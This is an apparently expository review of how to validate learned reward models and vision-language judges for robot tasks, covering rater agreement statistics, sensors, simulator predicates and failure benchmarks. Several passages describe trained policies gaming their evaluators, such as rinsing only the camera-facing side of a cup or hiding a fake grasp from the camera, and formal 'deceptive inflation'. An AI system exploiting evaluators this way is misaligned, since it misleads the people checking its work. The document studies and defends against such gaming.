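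Robometer has built-in outputs for progress, success and preference. Liang and colleagues started from a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and inserted a learned marker after each of eight video frames. Small networks use the model's internal state at each marker to estimate progress and the probability of success. Each marker has access only to the frames before it, so the model can score an attempt before it ends. The progress network assigns probabilities to ten levels between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. The preference output comes from a final marker, which is placed after a second video and has access to both. Both videos always have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

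The training recordings cover 21 kinds of robot and include many failures. Liang and colleagues tested how much the comparisons and the failures helped. A model trained only to predict progress had a Kendall's τ of 0.31 on recordings from unfamiliar settings. Learning from comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. This supports Tian and colleagues' suggestion that reward models are trained on too few failures.

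### What fine-tuning did for RoboJev

Chen built RoboJev-27B from JEV-27B-VL, a general VLM already adapted to give decisions but without robot-specific training. The robot training used 52,598 recordings to adjust a small set of weights added to the language part of the model, leaving the vision part unchanged. For some of the data, a penalty discouraged answers that differed from the original model's. RoboJev takes as input the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera.

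The comparison with the base model is unusually clean, because both received the same images and instructions.

| Test recordings | Number | RoboJev, balanced accuracy | Base model, balanced accuracy | RoboJev, AUROC | Base model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot used in training, all tasks | 268 | 95.2% | 88.1% | 0.993 | 0.979 |
| Same robot, only the two tasks left out of training | 80 | 92.5% | 91.3% | 0.986 | 0.978 |
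| Labs and robots left out of training | 459 | 78.2% | 79.4% | 0.890 | 0.900 |

The 268 recordings come from ArmnetBench, and the training data included other sessions in the same setup. On these recordings, fine-tuning added 7 points of balanced accuracy, with a 95% interval from 3 to 11. On the two tasks absent from training, the fine-tuned model judged 74 of 80 rollouts correctly, up from 73 before fine-tuning. In unfamiliar labs, the fine-tuned model did slightly worse, though the interval for the difference in AUROC includes zero.

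So the training seems to have taught RoboJev a lot about particular tasks in a particular setup and little about recognizing success in general. A lab that always uses the same robots and tasks could still benefit from tuning a judge on its own recordings. But a judge described as "trained on robot data" won't necessarily be better on that lab's robots than a strong general model. A version trained without the penalty on drifting had an AUROC of only 0.847 in unfamiliar labs, so the penalty probably prevented a larger drop in performance, although Chen trained each version only once.

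Fine-tuning can still help in other cases. Flamingo was close to chance in the playroom before training, and Robometer's small base model gained a lot from training on failures. Stronger base models plausibly gain less because they already have most of the abilities that general robot data can provide.

RoboJev's predicted probabilities also became less reliable in unfamiliar labs. They differed from the actual share of successes by an average of 3 percentage points on the familiar robot and 15 in the new labs, where they tended to be too low. On the same 459 recordings, Robometer ranked attempts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.818, but its balanced accuracy was only 59.8% at the fixed pass mark of 0.5. A lab could fix much of that by choosing a pass mark from its own labelled rollouts.

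The third set of test recordings came from public datasets, and one person labelled all 200 of them. RoboJev was right on 126 of 135 (93.3%), excluding 65 that the labeller found too unclear to judge. A researcher checking a training run can't ignore a third of the rollouts, especially if the policy has learned to finish with the object out of view. Chen also looked at the test sets while developing the model, and has not yet tested training a policy on RoboJev's verdicts.

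RoboJev's training data is another reason for caution in using it to check a learned reward. More than half of its training records (28,170) come from the collection that Liang and colleagues assembled for Robometer. Another 10,216 have labels on which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed, and Chen acknowledges that agreement doesn't remove errors the two models share. If RoboJev is used to check a reward from Robometer, both may have learned some of the same mistakes from the same videos, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between judges trained on separate data.

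### Checking a judge by the success rates it reports

Some researchers validate an automatic judge by comparing whole policies instead of single rollouts. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, set up robots that run evaluations around the clock, with one learned model to detect success and another to reset the scene. Its success rates closely matched those from evaluations run by people. *WorldGym* (2025) replaces the robot with a model that generates video of what would happen, and a VLM judges the video. Success rates in the generated world correlated with those of the same policies on real robots.

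This kind of agreement is useful for ranking policies, but it is a weak test of individual verdicts. If a judge has false-accept rate f and false-reject rate r, and a policy truly succeeds at rate p, the judge will on average report

q = f + (1 − f − r)p.

In the invented drawer example, the judge passes 15% of failures and rejects 25% of successes. At those error rates, policies that succeed 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the time would appear to succeed 21%, 33%, 45% and 57% of the time. The correlation between the true and apparent rates is 1, despite these errors and even though the weakest policy's apparent success rate is about double its true rate. In WorldGym's case, the comparison also tests the video generator and the judge together, so a mistake by one can hide a mistake by the other. A generated rollout also has no physical outcome that could settle a disputed verdict.

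Supporters of model judges can turn the same formula to their advantage. If they know f and r, they can solve for the true rate:

p = (q − f)/(1 − f − r).

In the drawer example, the judge passed 54 of 200 rollouts, or 27%. The correction gives (0.27 − 0.15)/0.60 = 20%, the true success rate. An imperfect judge can therefore give an accurate success rate, provided its error rates are the same for every policy it judges.

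Training can break that condition. In the earlier example where the trained policy's arm blocked the camera, the judge passed 57 of 200 rollouts. With the old error rates, the correction gives a success rate of 22.5% instead of the true 30%, so it misses most of the improvement. The correction can also overestimate success if training finds failures that the judge readily accepts. To use it safely, a researcher needs fresh human labels on rollouts from the trained policy. Even with 100 labelled failures, a measured false-accept rate of 15% would be compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 23%.

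## The view that the check should measure the physical outcome

Fresh human labels can correct a model judge only if people can tell from the video what happened, and sometimes the camera doesn't record it. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain. A robot can squeeze a glass almost hard enough to crack it and produce the same frames as a gentle grasp. A learned judge also can't detect help from off camera, such as an operator steadying the cabinet while the robot pulls. More raters or a better model won't solve this, because the video doesn't contain the information they need.

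A video judge may also share the errors of the reward it checks, as RoboJev might if it checked Robometer. Their agreement would then hide reward gaming. A sensor on the drawer can fail too, for example by slipping out of place, but there is no reason for it to fail on exactly the rollouts that look good on video.

### Success tests in a simulator

A simulator tracks every object's position, so a researcher can define success with a predicate, a test on the recorded state that returns true or false. For example, Luo and colleagues applied the 54 mm threshold for the middle drawer to simulator state that the reward models never received.

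Most tasks have several success conditions. In the stacking task, the red cube has to be within 6 mm of the right position and 12 mm of the right height, and tilt by no more than 20 degrees. For the last three control steps, it also has to touch the block without touching the gripper. The contact conditions matter because a cube that the gripper is still holding can look the same as one resting on the block.

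Researchers set different thresholds. *ManiSkill2* (2023), a simulated benchmark, counts a drawer as open only if it has reached 90% of its range and stopped moving. For a drawer that travels 300 mm, the threshold is 270 mm, five times the 54 mm in the other test. Researchers also check for success at different times. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on rewards from a video-language model, a rollout succeeds if it meets the condition at any moment. A robot that opened a drawer and then knocked it shut would pass that test but fail one that uses the final position.

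Saved measurements make these choices easy to revisit, whereas human raters might have to watch every video again to apply a new standard. Luo and colleagues recounted wrong-drawer failures with thresholds from 5 to 40 mm, and their main finding held at every threshold. They also counted all rollouts that opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm, including successes, which catches cases where the robot pulled out both drawers.

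### Sensors for real tasks

In experiments with a real robot, someone has to install the sensor. *The Door and Drawer Reset Mechanisms* (DuFrene, Strohbehn and colleagues, 2024) describes a test drawer built for under $400. A sensor at the back uses light to measure how far the drawer has moved, and a disc brake sets the resistance from 0 to 25 newtons. After each attempt, a motor winds the drawer shut. In two earlier studies of door opening, researchers had to measure the door's angle by hand.

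Physical measurements can mislead too. The drawer's handle contains 12 force sensors, which recorded less force during the pull when the brake was stronger, partly because the gripper slipped on the handle's silicone cover. Treating the readings as a direct measure of pulling force would have reversed the comparison.

A force-torque sensor, which measures pushes and twists, can provide more information. *PhysVLMM* (2026) uses recordings of people opening real doors and drawers with a handheld gripper that took these measurements 100 times a second. A similar sensor on a robot's wrist could distinguish a gentle pull from one that nearly tore off the handle, even if both left the drawer 60 mm open.

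The obvious instrument for checking a pour is a scale. The success criteria for a pouring robot in *PAVE* (2026) include a minimum amount to transfer and a limit on spilling. Scales under both containers could check these. If the beaker loses 50 g and the bowl gains 46 g, 4 g missed the bowl. A scale would also have shown that the robot in the coffee example stopped just short of the required weight.

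Each instrument measures only one kind of result, so a lab with a hundred tasks may need dozens of setups. Some results, such as a clean cup, have no simple sensor. *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) argues that programmed tests also tend to ignore how well a robot did the task. In the simulated attempts it drew on, people had graded 117 of 384 successful pickups (30%) as low quality.

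### Keeping the training reward out of the final check

Gao and colleagues say that if a learned judge supplied the reward during training, something else should evaluate the finished policy, because training may have exploited the judge's errors. Their example is a policy that makes a cup look clean without cleaning it.

To see how this works, suppose a judge passes any cup whose visible side is clean. The counts below are invented.

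| What the robot does | Rollouts before training | Rollouts after training | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washes the whole cup | 20 | 25 | Success |
| Rinses only the side facing the camera | 10 | 60 | Success |
| Leaves the cup dirty | 70 | 15 | Failure |

Before training, the judge classifies 90 of 100 rollouts correctly, which would look acceptable in a validation test. But a half-rinsed cup earns the same reward as a clean one and takes less work, so training makes half-rinsed cups common. The judge now accepts 85 of 100 rollouts when only 25 are successes. Its false-accept rate has risen from 12.5% (10 of 80 failures) to 80% (60 of 75), although the judge hasn't changed. Because the same model supplies both the reward and the verdict, the two rise together, and comparing them doesn't reveal the errors.

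Gao and colleagues suggest using an independent judge, a different kind of sensor, or human labels on a sample of rollouts. SOLE-R1 follows the rule by computing success from signals that neither the policy nor the reward model receives during training. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains language models to act as caregivers, uses a judge from the Qwen family for the training reward and Claude Opus 4.7 for the final evaluation. Using a different model family reduces the overlap, but in robotics two unrelated models that receive the same camera images could both pass the half-rinsed cup, whereas a person who picked it up and turned it round would reject it.

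The same reasoning applies to a programmed measure once a policy trains on it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a comparison of reward-design methods in which nine simulated humanoid policies for walking or crawling exceeded 75% of the reference reward. Human raters judged all nine unnatural. The simulator may have measured everything correctly, but the formula left out something people wanted from the movement.

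### When the programmed test is wrong

A predicate can be wrong even when its measurements are perfect. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the predicates in RoboCasa365, a simulator of household kitchens, with human labels on 6,500 rollouts of 65 actions. The predicates matched the labels on only 69.09% of rollouts. They accepted 22.32% of failures and rejected 37.16% of successes.

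Many of these errors arose because a predicate tested only part of the task. The predicate for placing a mug under a coffee dispenser required the mug to be nearby and the gripper to be away, so it passed a mug lying on its side. Another passed a blender lid that touched the blender without covering the opening. A third passed a rollout in which the robot turned the knob for a kettle's heat up instead of down, because the knob was still in the low range.

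The simulator had the information to catch at least two of these. A limit on tilt, like the one in the stacking task, would have caught the mug case, and comparing the knob's angle before and after would have caught the kettle case. Supporters of measurement can therefore say that the rules need improving. But someone has to think of each condition in advance, and the difficulty of doing so is the main reason for using human ratings.

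PROVE, the alternative that Lyu and colleagues propose, has a VLM write the conditions for each rollout before it receives any images of the result. For example, given only the instruction to turn on a toaster oven by setting the timer, the model lists four conditions: the timer is above zero, the indicator light is on, the control is in the "on" position, and the door is closed. After receiving pictures of the initial scene and the oven, it drops the condition about the door. An image generator then edits the initial picture to show what success might look like, and the model uses the edited picture to drop the condition about the indicator light, leaving those about the timer and the control.

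The model then checks those two conditions against 18 images from the last second of the rollout, taken by three cameras at six moments. The rollout passes only if the model confirms both. Fixing the conditions first keeps the model from changing them to fit what the robot did.

PROVE agreed with the human labels on 96.83% of rollouts. When the model also received the generated picture during the final check, agreement fell to 90.42%, probably because it penalized valid results that looked different from the picture. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, agreed with the human labels on 86.12% when it judged directly from the instruction and final images.

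### The blind audit

Lyu and colleagues then ran four other policies from the same 6,500 starting points, for a total of 26,000 rollouts. The predicates and PROVE disagreed on 8,677 of them. Annotators watched the video of each of these rollouts without knowing either verdict and decided whether the robot had succeeded. They agreed with PROVE in 8,280 cases (95.42%) and with the predicates in 397. In 7,733 of the disagreements, the predicates had marked the rollout as a success and PROVE had marked it as a failure.

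| Policy | Success rate by predicates | Success rate by PROVE |
|---|---|---|
| Awomo-0.5I | 86.75% | 46.29% |
| RLDX-1 | 69.98% | 40.11% |
| PRTS | 66.08% | 43.91% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.06% | 41.12% |

RLDX-1 drops from second place to last, although PROVE puts it only one percentage point behind GR00T N1.5.

The predicates' error rates also seem to vary from policy to policy. On the 6,500 rollouts with human labels, all from one policy, the predicates rejected 37% of successes. At that rate, they would pass only 63% of rollouts from a policy that never failed. Yet they passed between 66% and 87% of the rollouts from three policies that, according to PROVE, failed more than half the time. The formula for recovering the true success rate from a judge's known error rates would therefore give wrong results here, as it can for a VLM.

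The audit is strong evidence against these particular predicates, but it doesn't show that watching video is better than measuring the outcome. It covers only disagreements between the predicates and PROVE, so no one reviewed the 17,323 rollouts on which they agreed. PROVE's accuracy on the four policies would be 98.5% if all those shared verdicts were right, but about 92% if one in ten were wrong. The earlier comparison with human labels doesn't have this gap. PROVE agreed with those labels about as well as two annotators agreed with each other, but the comparison covers only one policy.

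The annotators also judged from video, so they couldn't credit the predicates for detecting anything the cameras missed. Suppose a fridge door stops 2 mm short of closing, and the predicate correctly fails the rollout while PROVE passes it. An annotator who can't see the gap would agree with PROVE's verdict. Closing a fridge is one of five actions, out of 65, that account for 157 of PROVE's 206 errors on the labelled rollouts. The others are closing a dishwasher or a blender lid and starting a kettle or a microwave. Lyu and colleagues attribute such errors to brief events, hidden contact and millimetre-scale gaps that the final frames show poorly. A switch or a position sensor would suit most of these actions well.

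All this evidence comes from one simulator, and Lyu and colleagues have not yet tested PROVE on a physical robot. PROVE also relies on the simulator to locate the target object for its reference picture, though they suggest an object detector or a photograph could do this on real hardware.

Even these flawed predicates were useful as an independent check. Lyu and colleagues trained a smaller model, PROVE-Lite, on PROVE's verdicts and used its scores as the reward for another policy. That policy's success rate, as measured by PROVE, rose by 6.41 percentage points. Some of this gain could have come from the policy exploiting errors that PROVE-Lite had learned from PROVE. But the success rate measured by the predicates, which were not used in the reward, rose by almost as much, 6.25 points.

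## Whether human raters agree, and whether they are right when they do

Lyu and colleagues measured the errors of PROVE and the simulator's predicates against human labels, and Chen did the same for RoboJev. Mistakes in those labels would make the measured error rates wrong. The simplest way to look for mistakes is to have a second person label the same rollouts without seeing the first person's answers. A disagreement means somebody is wrong or the question was unclear, while agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because two people can make the same mistake.

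### Correcting for agreement by chance

Raw agreement is the share of rollouts on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high even when neither rater is paying attention. If both pass 90% of rollouts at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own totals of passes and failures but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

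The same raw agreement can give quite different kappas. The table uses 95.4%, the agreement rate between PROVE's two annotators, and assumes that both raters pass the same share of rollouts. For that share, the middle row uses the initial policy's success rate on the drawer task.

| Share of rollouts each rater passes | Chance agreement, p_e | Kappa | Agreement on the rarer verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
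| 50% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 95% |
| 17.2% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 87% |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.74 | 77% |

The last column shows the reason for the drop. In 1,000 rollouts, 95.4% agreement leaves 46 disagreements. If each rater passes 900 rollouts and fails 100, the second rater must have passed 23 of the 100 that the first rater failed. That leaves a lot of doubt about the failed rollouts, which matter most when looking for proxy gaming.

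Kappa can therefore fall as a policy improves, even if the raters are as careful as before. A researcher who compares kappa before and after training should also report agreement on successes and on failures separately. Kappa is undefined when p_e equals 1, because the formula then divides by zero. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026), which compares an automatic judge of computer tasks with human reviewers, gives no kappa for the Chrome browser because the reviewers and the judge marked every sampled task as a failure. A robot that never succeeds early in training would cause the same problem.

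Kappa suits verdicts in a few categories. For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the rollouts. The rest comes from some raters being stricter than others and from noise. If V stands for the variance from each source, then

ICC for one rater = V_rollouts / (V_rollouts + V_raters + V_noise)

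ICC for the mean of k raters = V_rollouts / (V_rollouts + (V_raters + V_noise)/k)

Suppose the rollouts contribute a variance of 4.4 and the other two sources add up to 0.6. The ICC is 4.4/5.0 = 0.88 for one rater and 4.4/4.46 = 0.99 for the mean of ten. If a researcher then drops all the failures, the variance among the remaining rollouts might be only 1.2. With the same rater errors, the ICC for one rater would fall to 1.2/1.8 = 0.67. Like kappa, the ICC depends on the mix of rollouts as well as on the raters.

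### Agreement on pass or fail

The labels behind PROVE provide the clearest figure for pass-or-fail verdicts. One annotator labelled all 6,500 simulated rollouts from the instruction, the initial scene and the final frames from several cameras. The annotator followed a written rubric and could watch the full replay when the frames were ambiguous. A second annotator relabelled 1,000 random rollouts and gave the same verdict on 95.4% of them, with a 95% interval from 93.9% to 96.5%. About 58% of the full set were successes, and at that share, 95.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.91. (The blind audit's 95.42% counts only disputed rollouts, so it isn't comparable.)

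If the two annotators made mistakes independently and equally often, each was wrong on about 2.4% of rollouts. A perfect judge would then agree with either annotator on about 97.6% of rollouts. PROVE already agrees with the labels on 96.83%, so these labels could show only a small improvement by a later judge.

Small disagreements between annotators can also distort a comparison of a policy before and after training. Disagreement on 4.6% of 200 rollouts affects about nine of them. If a more lenient annotator judges the rollouts from after training, the policy could appear to gain about nine successes without improving. The same people should therefore judge both sets.

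PROVE's annotators had favourable conditions because each rollout showed a single action, such as closing a fridge, from several views. Disagreement limited the human raters in Du and colleagues' simulated playroom to a balanced accuracy of about 88%, but this is a different measure from PROVE's, so the two figures can be compared only roughly.

Both also come from simulation. For real robots, there seems to be no published figure for how often two people agree that a rollout succeeded. ArmnetBench, RoboArena and Chen's set of public recordings each relied on one person's verdict per rollout. Chen's labeller set some recordings aside as unclear, and two people forced to judge those might well have disagreed on many.

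### Agreement on quality

There is more evidence on whether people agree about how well a robot did a task. For *Eval-Actions*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 recordings of real robot arms, some controlled remotely by people and others by learned policies. Ten experts scored more than 6,000 of these from 1 to 10, considering task completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency. The intraclass correlation was 0.88 for a single expert's scores and 0.99 for the mean of all ten. The rank correlation between each expert and the consensus of the other nine averaged 0.91.

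The 0.99 means that another ten similar experts would probably produce nearly the same averages. A lab with one rater should expect reliability closer to 0.88, and perhaps lower, because the team told these experts whether each attempt had succeeded. Failures made up 37.4% of the attempts, and in ambiguous cases the experts considered completion first and then adjusted the score for the other criteria. Raters who know which attempts failed and mark them down will agree fairly well even if they differ on everything else. An ICC for the successes alone would show how much of the 0.88 comes from marking down known failures.

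Success and quality were only moderately related, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between the success label and the experts' mean score. Liu and colleagues also compared policies on five tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The RDT policy succeeded in 56% of its attempts and the ACT policy in 40%, but ACT had the higher average quality score, 3.70 against 2.43. These scores came from a model trained on the experts' ratings, so they only estimate how people would have rated the attempts. Training could plausibly turn a policy like ACT into one like RDT. If the reward measured completion and the raters scored quality, the reward would then rise while the ratings fell, even though the robot was completing the task more often.

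Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BOT-Scale*, had eight people rate 800 simulated rollouts of ten tasks from 1 to 5. The ICC for the mean of the eight ratings was 0.951, averaged over the tasks, and the correlation for a single rater was 0.821. To predict what more raters would add, the team used the Spearman-Brown formula, where r_1 is the reliability of one rater and r_k that of the mean of k raters:

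r_k = k r_1 / (1 + (k − 1) r_1)

Starting from a reliability of 0.821 for one rater, the formula gives 0.90 for two raters and 0.93 for three, while a ninth rater would add only 0.003 to the reliability of eight. A lab with little money would therefore get most of the benefit of adding raters from the second and third. The formula may overestimate reliability slightly here, since it predicts 0.97 for eight raters and the team's estimate from comparing halves of the panel was 0.959.

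About 63% of these rollouts were successes, so part of the agreement again reflects the easier distinction between success and failure. The average rank correlation between the team's automatic scorer and the human ratings was 0.79 on all rollouts but 0.59 on successes alone. Agreement between the raters would probably also be lower on successes alone, though perhaps by less.

In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by grading only successes. Two engineers watched 908 simulated rollouts that had met a programmed success criterion, including the 384 pickups behind the VISOR figure. They graded each one as high, medium or low quality, and a third person settled disagreements. Overall, 44% were high, 22% medium and 34% low.

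The team reports Cohen's kappa as "85%", though kappa isn't a percentage. If kappa was 0.85, the engineers gave the same grade to about 90% of the rollouts. If 85% was the raw agreement, kappa was about 0.77. Both calculations assume each engineer used the three grades in roughly the final proportions. Even the lower kappa is fairly good, and the engineers couldn't have reached it just by telling successes from failures. They did, however, have a detailed rubric with examples for each task.

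### What a rubric has to settle

Much of a verdict can also depend on small rules in the rubric. For the task of moving one object near another, the medium grade allows at most one drop and the definition of the low grade refers to more than two, so an attempt with exactly two drops falls between them. An attempt could also be graded low if the object ended up in a different orientation, because an open bottle might spill. The programmed criterion required only that the object end within 5 cm of its target.

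A pass-or-fail rubric has to specify whether a success must last. In the pickup task, an attempt met the criterion once the robot had lifted the right object at least 2 cm for five consecutive frames. The engineers' low grade therefore includes attempts where the robot lifted the object, dropped it and never picked it up again. Two raters could read the video of such an attempt correctly and still disagree, because one who looked at the last frame would call it a failure and one who watched for the lift would call it a success.

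Whether a rollout counts as a success also depends on its starting state. The engineers graded 908 rollouts and found another 79 that met the criterion but shouldn't have counted as successes, for example because the object was already in place when the scene began. Nearly all of the 79 came from the two tasks of putting one object in or on another, where they made up 21% of the rollouts that met the criterion. A rubric can prevent this confusion by requiring that the robot caused the result.

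Raters also need a rule for partial success. The drawer that stops at 50 mm fails the 54 mm criterion, but a person who reads "open the middle drawer" may reasonably pass it. If the training reward gives partial credit but raters can only pass or fail each attempt, the reward can rise as the drawer's final opening increases from 20 mm to 50 mm while the number of passes stays the same. That gap would come from the different scoring scales, not from gaming.

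Rubrics differ most clearly on retries and time. RoboReward instructs raters to judge the final state and ignore time limits, whereas the pickup rubric assigns the low grade for repeated failed attempts and significant delays. If a slow robot dropped a can twice before lifting it, a rater following RoboReward would give it full marks, while one following the pickup rubric would give it the lowest grade. If the operator stops every rollout after 60 seconds, a policy that has only learned to move faster will pass more often, so the rubric should specify whether running out of time is a failure or an unfinished attempt.

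Leaving such cases open can cause a lot of disagreement. If one rollout in ten is borderline and two raters each decide those by tossing a coin, they will disagree on 5% of all rollouts. That is slightly more than the total disagreement between PROVE's annotators. A written rule would remove these disagreements without helping raters see the rollouts more clearly, and the rule could be a poor one.

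When checking a reward, asking raters several narrow questions is safer than asking one broad one. On the drawer task, raters could record whether the middle drawer ended open, whether the upper drawer moved, how many times the robot tried, and whether anything fell. The researcher could later revisit the definition of success, as with saved measurements. The answers would also directly reveal a wrong-object failure, even if raters differed on how much credit it deserved.

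People can answer narrow questions quite consistently. In *RoboInF* (2026), an annotator marked events in 16 robot recordings twice, at least 24 hours apart, without seeing the first marks during the second session. For 24 matched moments of contact, the two times differed by an average of 0.052 seconds. Only one person did the marking, so this doesn't show that a second person would choose the same moments. A lab could similarly check whether a rater's standards have drifted by mixing some old rollouts into a later session.

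### When raters share a mistake

A high kappa or ICC shows that raters are consistent, but they can be consistently wrong. If the camera hides the failure in 10% of rollouts and two raters mark all of those rollouts as successes, the raters could agree on 95.4% of all rollouts while each is right on only about 88%.

Adding raters doesn't fix mistakes that all of them share. If three raters each make independent mistakes on 2.4% of rollouts, their majority verdict is wrong on only about 0.2%. But if the mistakes come from the camera angle, all three make them together, and the majority is wrong as often as a single rater.

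In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots without a programmed reward. Non-experts compared pairs of short clips, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes one robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

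Clips that looked like a grasp earned more reward, so training made them more common. The policy could learn this behavior without modeling the evaluators. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second evaluator watching the original clips from the same angle could easily have made the same mistake.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) formalises the problem. The world passes through states s, but the rater sees only observations o, which occur with probability P(o | s), and rates what seems to have happened. Training on these ratings favours the policy that looks best to the rater, which may not be the one that performs best.

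The paper proves that if the policy that looks best to people is not the one that performs best, it has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the policy gains by leading people to overestimate its results. In overjustification, it gives up some real performance so that people underestimate its results less.

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup in front of a single camera, and the raters all fail any rollout in which they can't see the cup. They would agree on those rollouts, but they would be wrong about any in which the robot picked up the cup while it was hidden from the camera.

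| What the robot does | Cup really picked up, per 100 rollouts | Rollouts the raters pass |
|---|---|---|
| Grasps the cup normally, but its forearm hides the cup in half of the successes | 80 | 40 |
| Grasps the cup and turns it towards the camera, sometimes dropping it | 60 | 60 |
| Lines up its fingers with the cup from the camera's angle without touching it | 0 | 90 |

A policy trained on these verdicts would learn to line up its fingers and never pick up the cup, which is deceptive inflation. If the raters learned to recognize this trick and marked those rollouts as failures, the policy would get the best verdicts by turning the cup towards the camera. It would then succeed 60 times instead of 80, which is overjustification.

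Two raters could watch 100 rollouts in which the robot only appears to grasp the object, and both pass the same 90 and fail the same 10. Their kappa would be 1, but both would be wrong about the 90 they passed.

The proof is about training on human verdicts. People who only check the results are less likely to be misled, but if they judge from the same camera view as the reward model, an arm position that hides the cup in that view will hide it from them too.

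### Making shared mistakes less likely

A side camera would have exposed the fake grasp. Extra views, like SOLE-R1's success signals, are most useful if the policy and the reward model never receive them. Raters can use an extra view even if the robot needs all its usual cameras for the task.

Raters should also watch full replays, because the final frames may not show that the robot knocked something over or opened the wrong drawer before closing it again. PROVE's annotators could watch the replay in ambiguous cases, but a rollout with a convincing last frame doesn't look ambiguous. When reward gaming is a concern, it makes sense to replay a random sample of the apparent successes as well.

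What raters know can also bias them. RoboArena already hides the policy's name, but raters also shouldn't know what reward a rollout earned or what another judge decided. The Eval-Actions experts didn't use the policy's identity, but they knew the recorded outcome. If that record was wrong, all ten received the same misleading hint, and a reader couldn't tell from their high ICC.

Raters may recognize a policy even when its name is hidden, because policies can move in distinctive ways. A model that Liu and colleagues trained on video and motion data could tell remote-controlled attempts from policy-controlled ones with more than 99% accuracy. An experienced rater might also be able to tell which rollouts were recorded after training. Mixing rollouts from before and after training in random order is still worthwhile, because it keeps gradual changes in a rater's standards from affecting one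 set more than the other. The two engineers who graded the 908 successes worked over 15 days, long enough for their standards to change.

To find out how reliable raters are, someone would need to compare their verdicts with measured outcomes on a real robot. The drawer task would suit this well. A sensor would record how far each drawer opened, first under the initial policy and then under one trained on a learned reward. Several people would independently judge the same rollouts, some from the reward model's camera and others from every available view, and an operator in the room would also record a verdict. Comparing verdicts within each group would show how consistent people are, and comparing the groups would show how much raters miss when they see only the reward model's view. Checking the verdicts against the sensor readings would show how often raters were wrong even when they all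 agreed.

The experiment would need many failures, including wrong-object failures, both before and after training. If raters mark about 5% of failures as successes, measuring that rate to within two percentage points takes roughly 450 failed rollouts for each policy. Measuring the rate separately for wrong-object failures would take about 450 more per policy. A drawer with a sensor is cheap to build, so most of the expense would be time spent running the robot and watching the recordings.

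## How often vision-language-model judges are wrong

A model judge's measured error rate depends on the recordings used to test it. Developers usually use recordings from one robot, one set of cameras and one labelling procedure, so a good score may not carry over to another lab. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore built FailBench from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. They kept each source's labels, inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand, and replaced those whose labels looked wrong or ambiguous. This probably makes FailBench a little easier than ordinary recordings, which still include ambiguous attempts.

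About three quarters of the 1,176 failures happened naturally. In most of the others, a person made a mistake on purpose or a researcher altered a successful recording. Altered recordings are easy to produce, but a judge can learn to recognize traces of the alteration without getting better at recognizing failure.

### Thirteen judges on fourteen sources

The thirteen judges are six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for general robot work, and five models built specifically to detect failures. The table gives their balanced accuracy, where 0.50 is chance. The mean leaves out one source that contains only failures. The last two columns show the sources with the highest and lowest scores across all judges.

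| Judge | Type | Mean | Staged mistakes (RoboFAC) | Assembly (REASSEMBLE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Specialist | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward 8B | Specialist | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
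| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Specialist | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Specialist | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Specialist | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

With a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the best judge would get about 23 in 100 verdicts wrong if half the attempts were successes. Its score ranges from 0.60 to 0.90 across sources, so a lab that tested it only on the staged mistakes would badly underestimate its errors on other sources.

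The assembly recordings show a remotely controlled arm handling small parts on a standard task board. None of the thirteen judges scored above 0.60 on them. In later runs with different settings, Gemma scored 0.61 on the full images and 0.65 with everything outside the relevant area blacked out, but these scores are still poor.

Navasardyan and colleagues think the difficulty depends on what a judge has to see. A model can usually tell whether a block moved to another table, but judging whether a peg is fully seated may depend on a few dozen pixels. They inferred this from a sample of errors and didn't label every attempt by the evidence it required. Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, which might settle many of the assembly cases, but the judges never received those signals.

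### Mistakes in both directions

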